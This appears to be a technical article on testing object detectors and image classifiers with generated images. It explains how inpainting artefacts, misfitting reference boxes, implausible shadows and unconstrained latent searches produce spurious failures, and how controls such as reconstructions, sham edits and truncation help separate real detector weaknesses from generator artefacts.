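Suppose a car grows by a factor g in width and height around the same centre, and the detector draws a perfect box around the bigger car. Its overlap with the old reference box is 1/g². The overlap is 0.69 with 20% growth and drops to 0.5, a common limit for a correct detection, at 41%. Beyond that, the program records a missed car and a false detection, although the detector placed its box correctly. The car's class can also change. If a sedan has grown into something that looks like a van, the program counts the detector's report of a van as an error because the label is still "sedan".

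In *Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation*, Boreiko, Hein and Metzen (2024) measured how well outpainting preserves the outlines of cars, using 120 scenes with two cars each and nine images per scene. They outlined each car with a segmentation model after outpainting and compared the result with the original mask. The standard inpainting model often enlarged the cars but preserved the pixels inside the original masks well, so a check that the original car is still intact would miss the enlargement. Combining the model with a second network that receives the position of the road preserved the outlines best.

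### Reference boxes that no longer fit

A painted object can also be smaller than the object it replaces, which matters for the main result of Mütze and colleagues. They selected 179 photographs from LostAndFound, a collection of street photographs with small obstacles on the road. Each selected photograph had exactly one labelled object of at least 3,000 pixels, which they covered with an oval mask based on its bounding box. The text prompt for the painted object combined up to four random nouns with the word "hybrid".

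Twenty versions of each photograph gave 3,580 images. Mütze and colleagues manually removed 41 failed inpaintings, in which the model had slightly changed the background or erased the original object without painting a new one. This left 3,539. With the prompt "object", Grounding DINO missed 582 of the painted objects (16.4%) and 25 of the 179 real ones (14.0%). If the failed inpaintings had been kept and counted as misses, the miss rate for painted objects would have been 17.4%.

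Mütze and colleagues summarised the results with the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, recall is the share of objects found, and the curve shows how the two change with the confidence threshold. When a box counted as correct if its overlap with the reference box exceeded 0.5, the area was 0.652 on the photographs and 0.659 on the inpainted images. Average precision, which also covers stricter overlaps up to 0.95, fell from 0.549 to 0.198. Grounding DINO found the inpainted objects about as well as the real ones, but its boxes matched the reference boxes much less closely. Mütze and colleagues suggest that a lack of photorealism could be the reason.

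The reference boxes are another possible explanation. In the captions to their example images, the authors describe the reference box as that of the original object. The new object has to appear somewhere within the oval but need not fill it. In a variant with single familiar objects, such as animals and furniture, they found that the painted objects were usually smaller and no longer matched their boxes. They therefore lowered the required overlap to 0.1 when comparing all their datasets.

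A moderate misfit would be enough to explain the drop. If every new object filled 80% of the width and height of its old box, a perfect box around the new object would have an overlap of 0.64 with the old one. That counts as correct at thresholds of 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60 and wrong at the other seven, from 0.65 to 0.95. A detector that drew a perfect box around every object would therefore score 1.0 at the loosest threshold and 0.3 on average over all ten. Grounding DINO's average score on the inpainted images was 30% of its score at the loosest threshold, compared with 84% on the photographs. Real misfits vary from object to object, so the close match with the example is partly luck.

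The comparison at an overlap of 0.1 is a rough test of whether the painted objects fit their boxes. If they do not, the looser limit should raise the scores more on inpainted images than on photographs. The table shows the area under the curve.

| Detector and prompt | Photographs, 0.5 | Photographs, 0.1 | Inpainted, 0.5 | Inpainted, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO, "object" | 0.652 | 0.679 | 0.659 | 0.806 |
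| Grounding DINO, "object on the street" | 0.358 | 0.384 | 0.344 | 0.547 |
| MDETR, "object on the street" | 0.221 | 0.245 | 0.158 | 0.284 |
| OmDet, "object on the street" | 0.273 | 0.286 | 0.371 | 0.480 |
| YOLO-World, "object on the street" | 0.587 | 0.675 | 0.285 | 0.372 |

Three of the four detectors gain much more on the inpainted images, while YOLO-World gains about 0.09 on both. So for most of these detectors, many boxes on painted objects overlapped the reference by 10% to 50%. Some of the 582 recorded misses were therefore probably detections with a box in the right place.

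The looser limit cannot show whether the inherited box or the detector's box was wrong. Poor photorealism might cause a detector to recognise only the head of a painted creature, and its box would then also have a small overlap with the inherited one. Rescoring against new boxes drawn by hand around the painted objects would show which was wrong, but Mütze and colleagues do not report doing this. The inherited box is still the better-supported explanation for much of the drop, because they observed the misfit in the single-object images and did not test photorealism.

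The 2024 experiments by Boreiko and colleagues also suggest that generated images do not by themselves ruin scores at strict overlaps. With the outpainting method that best preserved outlines, a Faster R-CNN detector's average detection probability for cars was 89% at an overlap of 0.5 and 66% when averaged over the stricter limits, so it kept about three quarters of its score. The same detector keeps about 70% on ordinary photographs, though that figure uses a different measure. Cars are also easier to outline than random hybrids.

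### Misses that cluster by scene

Mütze and colleagues found that the missed objects clustered in certain scenes, while most scenes had none. They inpainted the same photographs with different settings to make four datasets, and counted the misses per scene. The counts had correlations of 0.90 to 0.96 between the painted datasets, compared with 0.44 to 0.61 between each painted dataset and the original photographs. The misses seemed to depend more on where the model painted than on what it painted.

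The failures could still be spurious even though they cluster by scene. All versions of a scene share the same mask, reference box and piece of road, so a box shape that rarely fits, or a seam that stands out on cobblestones, would cause misses in the same scenes every time. This may be why results on the painted datasets correlate more strongly with each other than with results on the photographs. The correlation with the photographs is better evidence that the failures are genuine, because the real objects had no seam and fitted their boxes.

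The researchers then painted 2,000 objects at random positions in each selected scene, using a fixed box of 100 × 130 pixels. The misses still clustered within a scene, even when every painted object was a robot. An unusually shaped original object cannot explain these clusters, though a local seam still could. The clusters also moved when the researchers changed the detector or the prompt. Prompt wording had a large effect on the real photographs too, where Grounding DINO scored 0.652 with "object" and 0.052 with "something on the street".

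### Shadows and the direction of light

On flat ground in sunlight, upright objects cast parallel shadows. In a picture, their lines meet at one point on the horizon, directly below the sun if the sun is in view. A pedestrian of height h casts a shadow of length h/tan(α) when the sun is at an angle α above the horizon. For a height of 1.7 m, that is 2.9 m at 30° and 9.6 m at 10°. A street lamp is much closer than the sun, so two pedestrians under one lamp can correctly cast shadows in different directions. In the dusk example, the sun may already have set, leaving only a contact shadow, the soft dark patch where the pedestrian's shoes meet the road.

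Cutting and pasting an object usually leaves its shadow behind. A generator can add a new one. For example, the outpainting model that Boreiko and colleagues trained for SCROD adds shadows and reflections around the car. But a generator learns from pictures what shadows tend to look like and does not calculate where the light falls.

Sarkar, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!*, tested whether shadows in generated images differ from real ones. They first selected images that a pixel-based classifier could not reliably identify as real or generated. They then trained three more classifiers without the pixels, one using only the outlines of objects and their shadows, one using the straight lines in the image, and one using an estimate of the perspective at each point. Their areas under the ROC curve ranged from 0.72 to 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is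 perfect. Images with acceptable lines often failed the shadow analysis.

The outdoor photographs came from driving datasets, so the result is relevant to road scenes. The generators were Stable Diffusion XL, Kandinsky 3, DeepFloyd IF and PixArt-α, all from 2023, and current models may have different error rates. A classifier given only outlines might also detect differences in composition, such as larger or more central objects, so a high score does not prove that every flagged shadow is physically wrong.

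A detector may include a faulty shadow in a pedestrian's box. If the pedestrian is 60 pixels wide and the shadow adds 40 pixels to one side, the overlap with the correct box falls to 0.6. A shadow detached from its object may look like an animal or an obstacle and cause a false detection. A missing contact shadow removes a cue that something is standing on the road and could lower the detector's confidence. Small objects may be the most affected, since *Empirical Upper Bound, Error Diagnosis and Invariance Analysis of Modern Object Detectors* (2020) finds that detectors depend more on the surroundings when the object is small.

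In *Semantic Image Fuzzing of AI Perception Systems*, Woodlief, Elbaum and Sullivan (2022) copied cars and people from one street photograph into another at the same pixel position, without adding shadows. They accepted a combination only if the perspective was roughly compatible and the object's median brightness was within about 2% of that of the area it covered. They used the resulting 100,000 images to test five segmentation systems, which assign a class to every pixel and do not draw boxes around objects.

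In 1,157 of the 500,000 results (0.23%), the share of correctly labelled pixels fell by at least one percentage point. A distant pedestrian covers far less than 1% of an image, so a system could miss one completely without reaching that limit, and the low rate therefore does not show that missing shadows are harmless. Woodlief and colleagues also reviewed every result with a loss of five points or more, including a few from recoloured cars. For four of the five systems, they rejected 47% to 75% of the losses between five and ten points because the image could not have come from a real scene. The faults included cars at the wrong scale, cars on top of pedestrians and bright reflections under a cloudy sky, but the researchers give no separate count for missing shadows.

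None of these experiments shows that an implausible shadow alone causes a misdetection. Sarkar and colleagues tested whether a classifier can recognise generated images by their geometry, not whether a detector misses the objects in them. Woodlief and colleagues added an object without its shadow, so the object itself, its cut edge or the things it covered could each explain an error. If a detector misses a pedestrian whose shadow points towards the sun, the shadow is worth testing as a cause, but the failure remains unexplained until that test is done.

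## Why search collects artefacts

A generator may put a grid or an impossible shadow into only a few images in a hundred, so engineers who test on randomly generated images see few of these artefacts. A search raises that proportion because it generates more images like those on which the detector has already performed poorly.

### An objective that rewards any failure

A search over latent codes tries to find

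$$z^{*}=\arg\max_{z}\;L\big(D(G(z)),\,y\big)$$

Here G is the generator, D the detector, y the reference label and L the loss, which grows as the detector's output departs from the label. The formula has no term that separates a hard scene from a faulty image. Suppose the code sets both the scene s and the artefacts a, and the loss depends on both. A small change in the code then changes the loss at the rate

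$$\frac{dL}{dz}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial s}\frac{ds}{dz}+\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}\frac{da}{dz}$$

The search receives only the total loss, which combines the effects of the scene and the artefacts. If one step in the code darkens the dusk and raises the loss by 0.01, and another strengthens the grid on the pedestrian's coat and raises it by 0.03, the search takes the second step. It does so even if neither step causes a miss, so a faint grid can grow over many steps until the detector fails.

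The search can also raise the loss by making the label y wrong, for example by gradually fading the pedestrian out of the image while y stays the same.

### An example with invented numbers

In this invented example, 2% of a generator's random images contain an artefact that affects the detector, 0.5% show a triggering condition, and no image has both. The detector fails on 30% of the images with artefacts, 40% of those with triggering conditions and 1% of the rest. A search then raises the share of images with artefacts to 40% and the share with triggering conditions to 5%.

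| Image contains | Failure rate | Share of random images | Failures per 10,000 random images | Share of searched images | Failures per 10,000 searched images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artefact | 30% | 2% | 60 | 40% | 1,200 |
| Triggering condition | 40% | 0.5% | 20 | 5% | 200 |
| Neither | 1% | 97.5% | 97.5 | 55% | 55 |
| Total | | | 177.5 | | 1,455 |

Artefacts cause about 34% of the failures under random sampling and about 82% under search. Of 1,000 failures from the search, 825 come from artefacts, 137 from triggering conditions and 38 from neither. (This counts every failure on an image with an artefact as caused by it, although about one in thirty would probably have happened anyway.)

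The artefact share would rise even if the search did not select for artefacts. If the search multiplied both shares by ten, to 20% and 5%, artefacts would cause 69% of the failures, because failures on ordinary images would be a much smaller part of the total.

Search can still be useful because it requires fewer images. In this example, the engineers need about 6,900 searched images to collect 137 failures from triggering conditions, compared with 68,500 random ones. They also have fewer failures to sort, 1,000 from the search compared with about 1,200 from the random images. An engineer who skips the sorting will still be wrong about most of the failures, because only 137 of the 1,000 come from triggering conditions.

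### How much freedom a search has

Random sampling draws every code from the distribution used in training, regardless of the detector's results. Artefacts therefore appear at their usual rate, and testing for longer does not make them stronger.

An evolutionary search breeds new codes from those with the highest loss. Selection alone would not necessarily favour artefacts. If only failing images have offspring, and each offspring keeps its parent's artefact or triggering condition, the failure rates above imply that every round multiplies the ratio of triggering conditions to artefacts by 40/30. After five rounds, triggering conditions outnumber artefacts. For the search to end up with 40% artefacts and 5% triggering conditions, artefacts must be easier to create or pass on. This is plausible, because a grid on a coat can survive a change of street, pose or weather, while a dark coat against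 wet asphalt at dusk stops being a hard case if the coat, the road surface or the light changes.

The number of quantities that the search may vary also matters. Weissl, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024), in *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing*, present Mimicry, an evolutionary tool that tests image classifiers with a StyleGAN generator. StyleGAN converts the random code into a second code, w, with separate layers for shape, texture and colour. Mimicry starts from an image that the classifier gets right, such as a car, and looks up the classifier's second most likely answer, say a truck. It then generates a truck and mixes the two codes layer by layer:

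$$w'=\kappa\,w_{\text{car}}+(1-\kappa)\,w_{\text{truck}}$$

The search varies only the mixing weights κ, one per layer, and uses up to 15,000 classifier predictions for each result. It looks for weights at which the classifier is equally confident in both classes, and a second objective favours weights that differ from earlier ones.

Sinvad, which adds random noise to the code of a variational autoencoder, has more freedom. On ten ImageNet classes, the classifier's two most likely answers no longer included the original class in 59% of Sinvad's results and 7% of Mimicry's. The tools use different generators, so the search method may not explain the whole gap. Mimicry's objective also has the weakness described above, since neither of its terms measures the content of the image. An image that is half car and half truck gets a perfect score for balance, although a person could not name its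 class either.

Gradient guidance has the most freedom. It uses derivatives of the detector's loss to find the change in the code that raises the loss fastest. In a code of n numbers, a small step along the gradient raises the loss about √n times as much as a step of the same length in a typical random direction changes it. The latent diffusion models described earlier represent an image of 512 × 512 pixels as 64 × 64 cells of 4 numbers, so n is 16,384 and √n is 128. The gradient can combine thousands of changes that are each too small for a random mutation to reveal as useful. Together these changes need not depict anything. They can form an adversarial perturbation that affects only the network under test, and such a pattern also counts as an artefact.

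### Drift out of the trained region

Many generators train on codes whose numbers are drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The square of each number averages 1, so a code of 512 numbers has a squared length near 512 and a length near 22.6. The standard deviation of the length is only about 0.7, so almost all codes lie in a thin shell between lengths of 20.5 and 24.7. The generator is barely trained on codes outside this shell, so it may produce incoherent images from them.

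An unconstrained search can leave the shell through a series of small changes. Riccio and Tonella describe a Sinvad mutation as adding a Gaussian random value, which raises the expected squared length of the code by 1. For a code of 512 numbers, the length is about √612, or 24.7, after 100 accepted mutations, which is the edge of the shell, and about 32 after 512. This assumes that selection does not depend on length. If longer codes produce stranger images and those images make the network fail, the length grows faster.

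Rescaling the code to a length of 22.6 after every step only partly solves the problem. A code with a single entry of 22.6 and 511 zeros has the right length, but random sampling would never produce it. Staying in the trained region also doesn't remove the artefacts that already occur there. In the invented example, 2% of the images have artefacts even though their codes are ordinary.

Diffusion models can drift too, although the code is harder to follow. Guidance changes the partly denoised image at every step, so the network must denoise an input that differs from those it was trained on. Denoising may undo part of the change or turn it into something unintended.

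### Guided inpainting for driving

Zarei and colleagues' guided inpainting applies gradient guidance to an object detector. Their prompts already specified difficult conditions such as fog, glare and snow, and they report no failure rate for the same prompts without guidance. Their 6.58% failure rate therefore doesn't show how many failures were due to the guidance rather than the conditions. On 76 generated car images, the detector's mean confidence in the car was still 0.91, so the guidance may have been mild, or the denoising may have undone much of it.

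Some of the failures look genuine. The cars the detector missed tended to be in low-contrast images with fog or rain, which would also make a car harder to see in a photograph. Roadside trees and signs often caused false detections, and in some images the detector mistook a car for a truck because a strip of road was visible behind the car's roof.

Zarei and colleagues also checked whether the failures persisted. The detector still failed after they edited a failing image to make the car red or blue, or to change the season to winter, and it kept failing in the frames of a video generated from a failing image. These checks are weaker evidence than they appear because each starts from the failing image. The edits aim to leave everything else unchanged, and the video model uses the failing image as its first frame and keeps later frames consistent with it. Odd road markings that confused the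 detector in the original could carry over along with the fog.

### Images that convince only one network

In *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023) tested whether guided generation changes what an image shows or only how one network classifies it. They took 50 photographs from each of six ImageNet classes, added noise up to the halfway point of the diffusion process, and then removed it while using a classifier to guide each image towards a similar class, for example from cheetah to leopard. If the result really shows a leopard, other classifiers should also label it a leopard.

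In the main set-up, Väth and colleagues used a helper classifier, trained to resist adversarial perturbations, to keep the guidance from exploiting meaningless patterns. They replaced the guiding classifier's gradient with the helper's, projected to within 30° of the original. They then repeated the experiment without the helper. The table shows how often the guiding classifier predicted the new class, and the range across four other trained classifiers.

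| Guiding classifier | With helper: itself | With helper: others | Without helper: itself | Without helper: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 99% | 32–43% | 98% | 3–10% |
| UNet | 99% | 36–57% | 95% | 5–30% |
| ConvNeXt | 95% | 28–54% | 83% | 1–20% |
| Swin | 90% | 30–64% | 71% | 1–28% |
| Robust ResNet-50 (the helper itself) | 84% | 66–76% | 84% | 65–76% |

The results without the helper are closest to an unconstrained search for failures. The four ordinary classifiers changed their answers on 71% to 98% of the images, but the other classifiers assigned the new class to at most 30%. Most of the changes therefore affected only one network's answer and did not turn the animal or dish into another. The other classifiers assigned the new class to the robust classifier's images much more often, which suggests that the amount of meaningless change depends on the network under test as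 well as on the search. A sixth trained classifier, SimCLR, assigned the new class to only 45% of its own images with the helper.

The other classifiers are an imperfect substitute for people, since they can share a weakness or miss a real change. The task also differs from making a detector miss a pedestrian. But both tasks guide a generator with one network's output, and the experiment shows how easily guidance can achieve the desired output without producing the intended content.

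Väth and colleagues also tested guidance by a network with random weights. Its gradients contain no information about leopards, so its guidance should add nothing meaningful. As expected, this network never assigned the new class to an image. The trained classifiers, however, assigned it to 14% to 23% of the images. Väth and colleagues traced this to the helper, which had supplied useful directions of its own. Without the helper, the share fell to between 0% and 4%.

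Engineers can use a detector with random weights in the same way to find out which failures their test pipeline produces by itself. If guidance by this detector also produces images on which the real detector fails, the prompt, the generator or some other part of the pipeline caused those failures, rather than the real detector's gradients.

### Better models and invalid failures

Improving a detector can increase the share of failures found by search that are due to artefacts. In the invented example, suppose engineers halve the detector's failure rates on triggering conditions and ordinary images but do not change its response to artefacts. The artefact share then rises from 82% to 90%, because there are fewer genuine failures to find.

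Riccio and Tonella (2020), in *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, observed a related effect with DeepJanus, an evolutionary tool that looks for pairs of similar inputs where the system handles one correctly and fails on the other. It favours pairs that differ from those already found. They ran it on two systems, a handwritten digit classifier and a lane-keeping system in a driving simulator, using a good and a poor version of each.

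The good digit classifier had an accuracy of 99.11% and the poor one 84.34%. People looked at 90 failures from each and misread 21 of the good classifier's digits, compared with 8 of the poor one's. For lane keeping, a road was invalid if it had a bend tighter than US design guidelines allow at the car's speed (a minimum radius of 47 feet at 15 mph). Of the 142 roads on which the good system failed, 141 were invalid, compared with 173 of 229 for the poor system.

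DeepJanus moves the control points of digit outlines and roads and has no neural generator, so generator artefacts do not cause these failures. The common factor is the search. Because a good system handles most inputs near the starting point, the search has to move further away to find a failure.

Riccio and Tonella treat this as a good result, because a system that fails only on unreadable digits or impossible roads has no failures that matter. That conclusion holds only if the search had a fair chance of finding valid failures. A search that stops after a fixed number of failures may collect only invalid ones and stop before it finds a rare valid one.

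### Truncation

One way to restrain a search is to keep its codes close to ordinary ones. Truncation moves each code towards the average code w̄:

$$w'=\bar w+\psi\,(w-\bar w),\qquad 0<\psi\le 1$$

With ψ = 1 the code stays as it is, and smaller values give more typical but less varied images.

Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026) measured the effect in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, using the StyleGAN generators used for Mimicry. For each starting code, they looked for the smallest mixture with another class that changed the classifier's prediction. They collected 25 such failures per setting, and two people who did not know the setting judged whether each image was still a valid example of its original class. An adaptive version lowered ψ for each starting code only as far as necessary. The table covers handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs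 (CIFAR-10). Diversity is the average perceptual distance between valid images.

| Images | Truncation | Starting codes used | Valid failures out of 25 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | none | 504 | 11 | 0.194 |
| Digits | ψ = 0.6 | 455 | 20 | 0.152 |
| Digits | ψ = 0.5 | 448 | 17 | 0.143 |
| Digits | adaptive | 161 | 15 | 0.252 |
| Photographs | none | 275 | 13 | 0.424 |
| Photographs | ψ = 0.6 | 158 | 17 | 0.383 |
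| Photographs | ψ = 0.5 | 118 | 16 | 0.338 |
| Photographs | adaptive | 255 | 13 | 0.421 |

Moderate truncation nearly doubled the number of valid failures for digits, which is probably not due to chance. The gain from 13 to 17 for photographs could well be due to chance. In the third collection, which contains clothing pictures, 23 of the 25 failures were valid without truncation, so there was little to improve. The study covers only small classifiers. A valid image can also still contain the artefact that caused the failure.

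Truncation can also produce failures. When Merabishvili and colleagues lowered ψ without mixing in another class, some classifiers changed their answers as ψ fell. In one case, the classifier was right about a digit at ψ = 1, where it was unreadable, but wrong at ψ = 0.55, where it was readable.

These results do not show how many failures truncation causes the search to miss, because every setting ended with 25 failures. The invented example gives an idea of how many there could be. Suppose its triggering condition appears only when one Gaussian number in the code exceeds 2.58, which happens in 0.5% of images. With ψ = 0.6, the number has to exceed 4.29 before truncation, which happens in about one in 113,000 images. An artefact that depends on another number in the same way would fall from 2% of images to about 0.03%. Artefacts would then outnumber triggering conditions by 35 to 1 instead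 of 4 to 1. Real codes are less tidy, but the calculation shows that truncation helps only if the artefacts lie further from the average than the scenes the engineers are looking for.

### Penalties and codebooks

Instead of moving every code, engineers can subtract from the objective a penalty that grows as the code's length departs from the typical value, √n:

$$\max_{z}\;L\big(D(G(z)),y\big)-\lambda\big(\lVert z\rVert-\sqrt{n}\big)^2$$

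With λ = 0.1 and 512 numbers, a code of length 25.6 is 3 units from √n, so it has to raise the loss by more than 0.9 to be worth choosing. A penalty on the code's Gaussian likelihood would instead pull the search out of the shell towards the centre, where random codes almost never fall, because the most likely single code is all zeros. Either penalty is the same for a rare street scene and a broken image if their codes are equally unusual, so a large λ suppresses both, while a small one lets the search drift away from typical codes.

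A codebook sets a stricter limit, because the autoencoder can decode only combinations of entries from a learned list. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (Duan, Dwyer and Yang, 2026) uses one in a tool called LATTE, which moves the code of a photograph up to halfway towards that of another class, replaces each part with the nearest entry on the list and decodes the result. LATTE makes one such move per test image and does not use the classifier's answers to refine it.

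On ImageNet, with the classifier VGG19 and the same budget of test images, LATTE recorded 6,137 failures, Mimicry 5,614 and Sinvad 942. LATTE's images also stayed closest to their originals, with an average distance of 0.066 in the features of a separate vision model, compared with 0.114 for Mimicry and 0.093 for Sinvad. But Duan and colleagues counted every change from the classifier's answer on the original photograph as a failure, and they acknowledge that such a change is not definitive proof of an error. The new answer may be correct if the image has moved halfway to another class, and the autoencoder's loss of detail could also change the answer. A combination of entries from the list can also produce a pedestrian who could not exist, even though the decoder was trained on each entry.

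### Changing one feature at a time

A search that changes one feature per test gives engineers a better chance of seeing what caused a failure. Detect, a tool by Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026), in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, does this with the channels inside StyleGAN, each of which ideally controls one visible property. It first estimates how strongly each channel affects the output F of the model under test. If the gradient is not available, Detect changes channel c by a small amount Δ and measures the difference:

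$$\alpha_c=\frac{F(G(s+\Delta e_c))-F(G(s))}{\Delta}$$

Here s is the list of channel values and e_c selects channel c. Detect keeps the most influential channels and changes each one in the direction that lowers the model's confidence. The step must be large enough to see but small enough to avoid artefacts. A vision-language model then describes what changed and labels it as relevant or irrelevant to the task. If a glasses classifier's confidence drops when only the eyebrows or the sunlight change, Detect reports a robustness failure. If the feature is relevant, such as the glasses themselves, Detect adjusts the step until the image is close to the point where the classifier's prediction changes.

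The channels are not completely separate. Chen and colleagues cite a disentanglement score of 0.75 for them, compared with 0.54 for the w codes that Mimicry mixes. When a change to the glasses also slightly alters the shading or an eyebrow, they attribute the effect to the glasses and ignore the other changes. This keeps the results simple, but they could also be ignoring a small artefact. The screening step may also favour channels that produce artefacts, because it selects the channels that affect the model most.

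Changing one feature at a time misses failures that need a combination of features. A detector may find a pedestrian in a dark coat at noon and one in a light coat at dusk, yet miss one in a dark coat at dusk. With 1,000 channels, there are 1,000 single changes to test but 499,500 pairs, before counting different step sizes. Engineers can test the pairs they suspect, such as clothing and light, but then they depend on guesses to find the rare combinations that the search was meant to find.

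## Controls that isolate the artefact

When a search finds an image in which the detector misses a pedestrian, engineers have to find out whether the scene or the generator caused the miss. No editing tool is precise enough to remove only the artefact, so they have to approximate. To measure how often the generator causes misses, they can pass a photograph through the generator without editing it, or regenerate part of the photograph with the same content. To test a particular failure, they can repair the suspect region or copy the artefact into a photograph on which the detector succeeds.

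### Passing a photograph through the generator

In a reconstruction control, engineers take photographs with labelled pedestrians, have the generator reproduce each one without edits, and run the detector on both versions. If the detector finds fewer pedestrians in the copies, the generator causes misses even when it edits nothing. The control has to start from photographs because a generated image has already been through the decoder and hardly changes on a second pass.

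The copies should go through the same processing as the test images, including the same decoder version. Pandey's forensic tests showed that even nearly identical decoders leave different traces, and the official Stable Diffusion XL repository contains two such decoders. Pandey also found that shrinking images from 1,024 to 256 pixels before copying them weakened the trace considerably. Engineers should therefore make the copies at the generator's working size and resize them for the detector afterwards.

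A reconstruction can also erase the object. Jeong and colleagues point out that an object smaller than about 8 pixels shares its latent cell with its surroundings. If a distant pedestrian is missing from the reconstruction, a detector output with no pedestrian is correct.

Comparing totals can hide both losses and gains. If the detector finds 900 of 1,000 pedestrians in the photographs and 840 in the copies, it may have lost 60 and gained none, or lost 140 and gained 80. Gains can be large. In *Compressing Sensor Data for Remote Assistance of Autonomous Vehicles*, the detector found up to twice as many cars in a reconstruction as in the original. Engineers should count losses and gains separately, because a detector whose result changes for 220 of 1,000 pedestrians is unreliable on any single generated image.

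*LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra et al., 2023) used a reconstruction control for image classifiers. The tool captions a photograph, uses a language model to change one detail of the caption, and uses Stable Diffusion to edit the photograph to match. Before editing, it works backwards through the diffusion process to find noise from which Stable Diffusion can reproduce the original photograph, and this reproduction serves as the control. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 15 ImageNet classes.

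| Test images | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | ConvNeXt | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 79.9 | 85.4 | 85.4 | 56.3 |
| Reconstructions | 79.9 | 85.4 | 85.2 | 55.9 |
| Edits with a random word changed | 78.8 | 81.9 | 85.8 | 50.1 |
| LANCE edits | 74.0 | 79.0 | 81.2 | 48.3 |

Accuracy hardly changed on the reconstructions, so Prabhu and colleagues conclude that the generation process did not cause the losses on edited images. The control does not fully support this conclusion, because an edit alters a photograph more than a reconstruction does. They measured a Fréchet inception distance of 13.6 for the reconstructions and 55.4 for the LANCE edits. This distance compares the features of two sets of images and is 0 for identical sets. Part of the difference is intended, such as a new background, but the edits may also contain artefacts that the reconstructions lack.

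### How much of a loss belongs to the edit

Suppose a detector finds 90% of pedestrians in noon photographs, 84% in reconstructions of those photographs, and 70% after a generator has edited the photographs to show dusk. The total loss is 20 percentage points, and reconstruction alone accounts for 6. If the two effects add, dusk accounts for at most the other 14 points. It may account for less, because the edit may have introduced artefacts that the reconstruction did not.

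| | Noon | Dusk |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 90% | not measured |
| Generator's images | 84% | 70% |

If the effects add, the detector would find 76% of the pedestrians in dusk photographs. The true figure could be 82% if dusk leaves the detector with so little margin that the generator's artefacts reduce detection by 12 points there instead of 6. Dusk itself would then lower detection by only 8 points. The figure could also be 71% if the artefacts mostly affect pedestrians the detector would miss at dusk anyway. Dusk would then lower detection by 19 points, more than the supposed maximum. Even a small set of real dusk photographs would help, provided its pedestrians are about as large and as visible as those in the noon set.

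### Separating lost detail from added traces

A reconstruction both loses detail and gains traces of the decoder, so a lower detection rate does not show which of the two matters. Pandey's Déjà VAE, a method for recognising generated images, separates them with a third version of each photograph. Besides the photograph x and its autoencoder copy R(x), he made a blurred version x̃, choosing the width of the blur so that

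$$\mathrm{PSNR}(x,\tilde{x})=\mathrm{PSNR}(x,R(x))$$

The blurred version and the copy are equally far from the photograph as measured by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which depends only on the average squared difference between pixels. The blurred version has lost detail but has never been through the autoencoder. All three versions went through the same JPEG compression, so compression cannot explain any difference between them.

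Pandey trained a classifier to label the copies as generated and the other two versions as real. When he left out the blurred versions, the classifier learned to treat softness as a sign of generation. Its false alarms on degraded photographs rose from 5.0% to 29.8% on one benchmark.

The same three versions could also test an object detector, without training a classifier. Suppose the detector from the example finds 90% of pedestrians in the photographs, 87% in the blurred versions and 84% in the copies. Lost detail could explain about 3 points of the 6-point drop, and the other 3 would have another cause, such as a grid or an invented texture.

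Two changes would make this test more suitable for road scenes. The blur should match the copy's error within the pedestrian's box, not over the whole image, because sky and asphalt fill most of a road photograph and are easy to reproduce. Engineers should also compare how much detail the blurred image and the copy have lost at each spatial frequency. Some of the copy's error comes from texture that the decoder invented, so a blur that matches the total error may remove more real detail than the autoencoder did. The test would then overstate the effect of lost detail and understate the effect of the traces.

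The test has to use the detector the engineers want to check, because networks differ in how they respond to blur. Pandey's measure rated blurred photographs as less likely to be generated than sharp ones in the middle layers of DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model, but as more likely in some middle layers of CLIP.

### Editing without changing the content

A sham edit runs the editing process without asking for a change. If engineers have edited a noon photograph of a pedestrian to look like dusk, they run the same editor with the same settings and ask for noon. If the detector now misses the pedestrian, the editing process alone can cause a miss. If the detector still finds the pedestrian, editing alone was not enough at noon, though it might be at dusk, when the detector's margin is narrower.

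*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) compares removing an object from each of 500 images with a sham edit, in which the same editor processed the same images with an instruction to preserve the content. The vision-language model changed its answer on 9.4% of the images after a removal and on 3.6% after a sham edit. When the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, the figures were 13.8% and 8.0%. Removing objects therefore had an effect of its own, but with written reasoning the sham edits changed more than half as many answers as the removals. Some of those changes might also occur if the model answered twice about an untouched image.

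A sham edit can be too mild a control, because an editor with nothing to change may leave the image almost as it was. An irrelevant change of similar size, such as different clouds, is a stricter control. In Prabhu and colleagues' experiment, the edits made by changing a random word come close to this. Their distance from the photographs was 51.6, nearly as large as the LANCE edits' distance. ResNet-50 lost about 1 point on the random edits and about 6 on the LANCE edits, so editing itself explains little of this classifier's loss. CLIP lost about 6 points on the random edits and 8 on the LANCE edits. It may be sensitive to editing artefacts, but changing a random word can also alter something relevant to the classification.

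Wrong labels are another possible cause of the LANCE losses. One edit, for example, replaced a typewriter with a stapler in an image labelled "space bar". Fifteen people checked 50 of the edited images and rated them 4.2 out of 5 for realism and 4.5 for making only relevant changes. They considered the original label still plausible for 95%. Prabhu and colleagues argue that faulty edits are too rare to matter much, but the losses are small too. ResNet-50 was right on about 80% of the photographs, so if the other 5% of edited images no longer showed their class and it changed its answer on all of them, that would account for about 4 of the 6 accuracy points it lost.

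Sham edits are less useful when the pedestrian is in the repainted region. An inpainting model prompted with "a pedestrian in a dark coat" paints a different person, perhaps in a lighter coat, and the coat may then change the detector's result. Engineers can avoid this by repainting only the surroundings, or average out the differences by repeating the edit with several random seeds.

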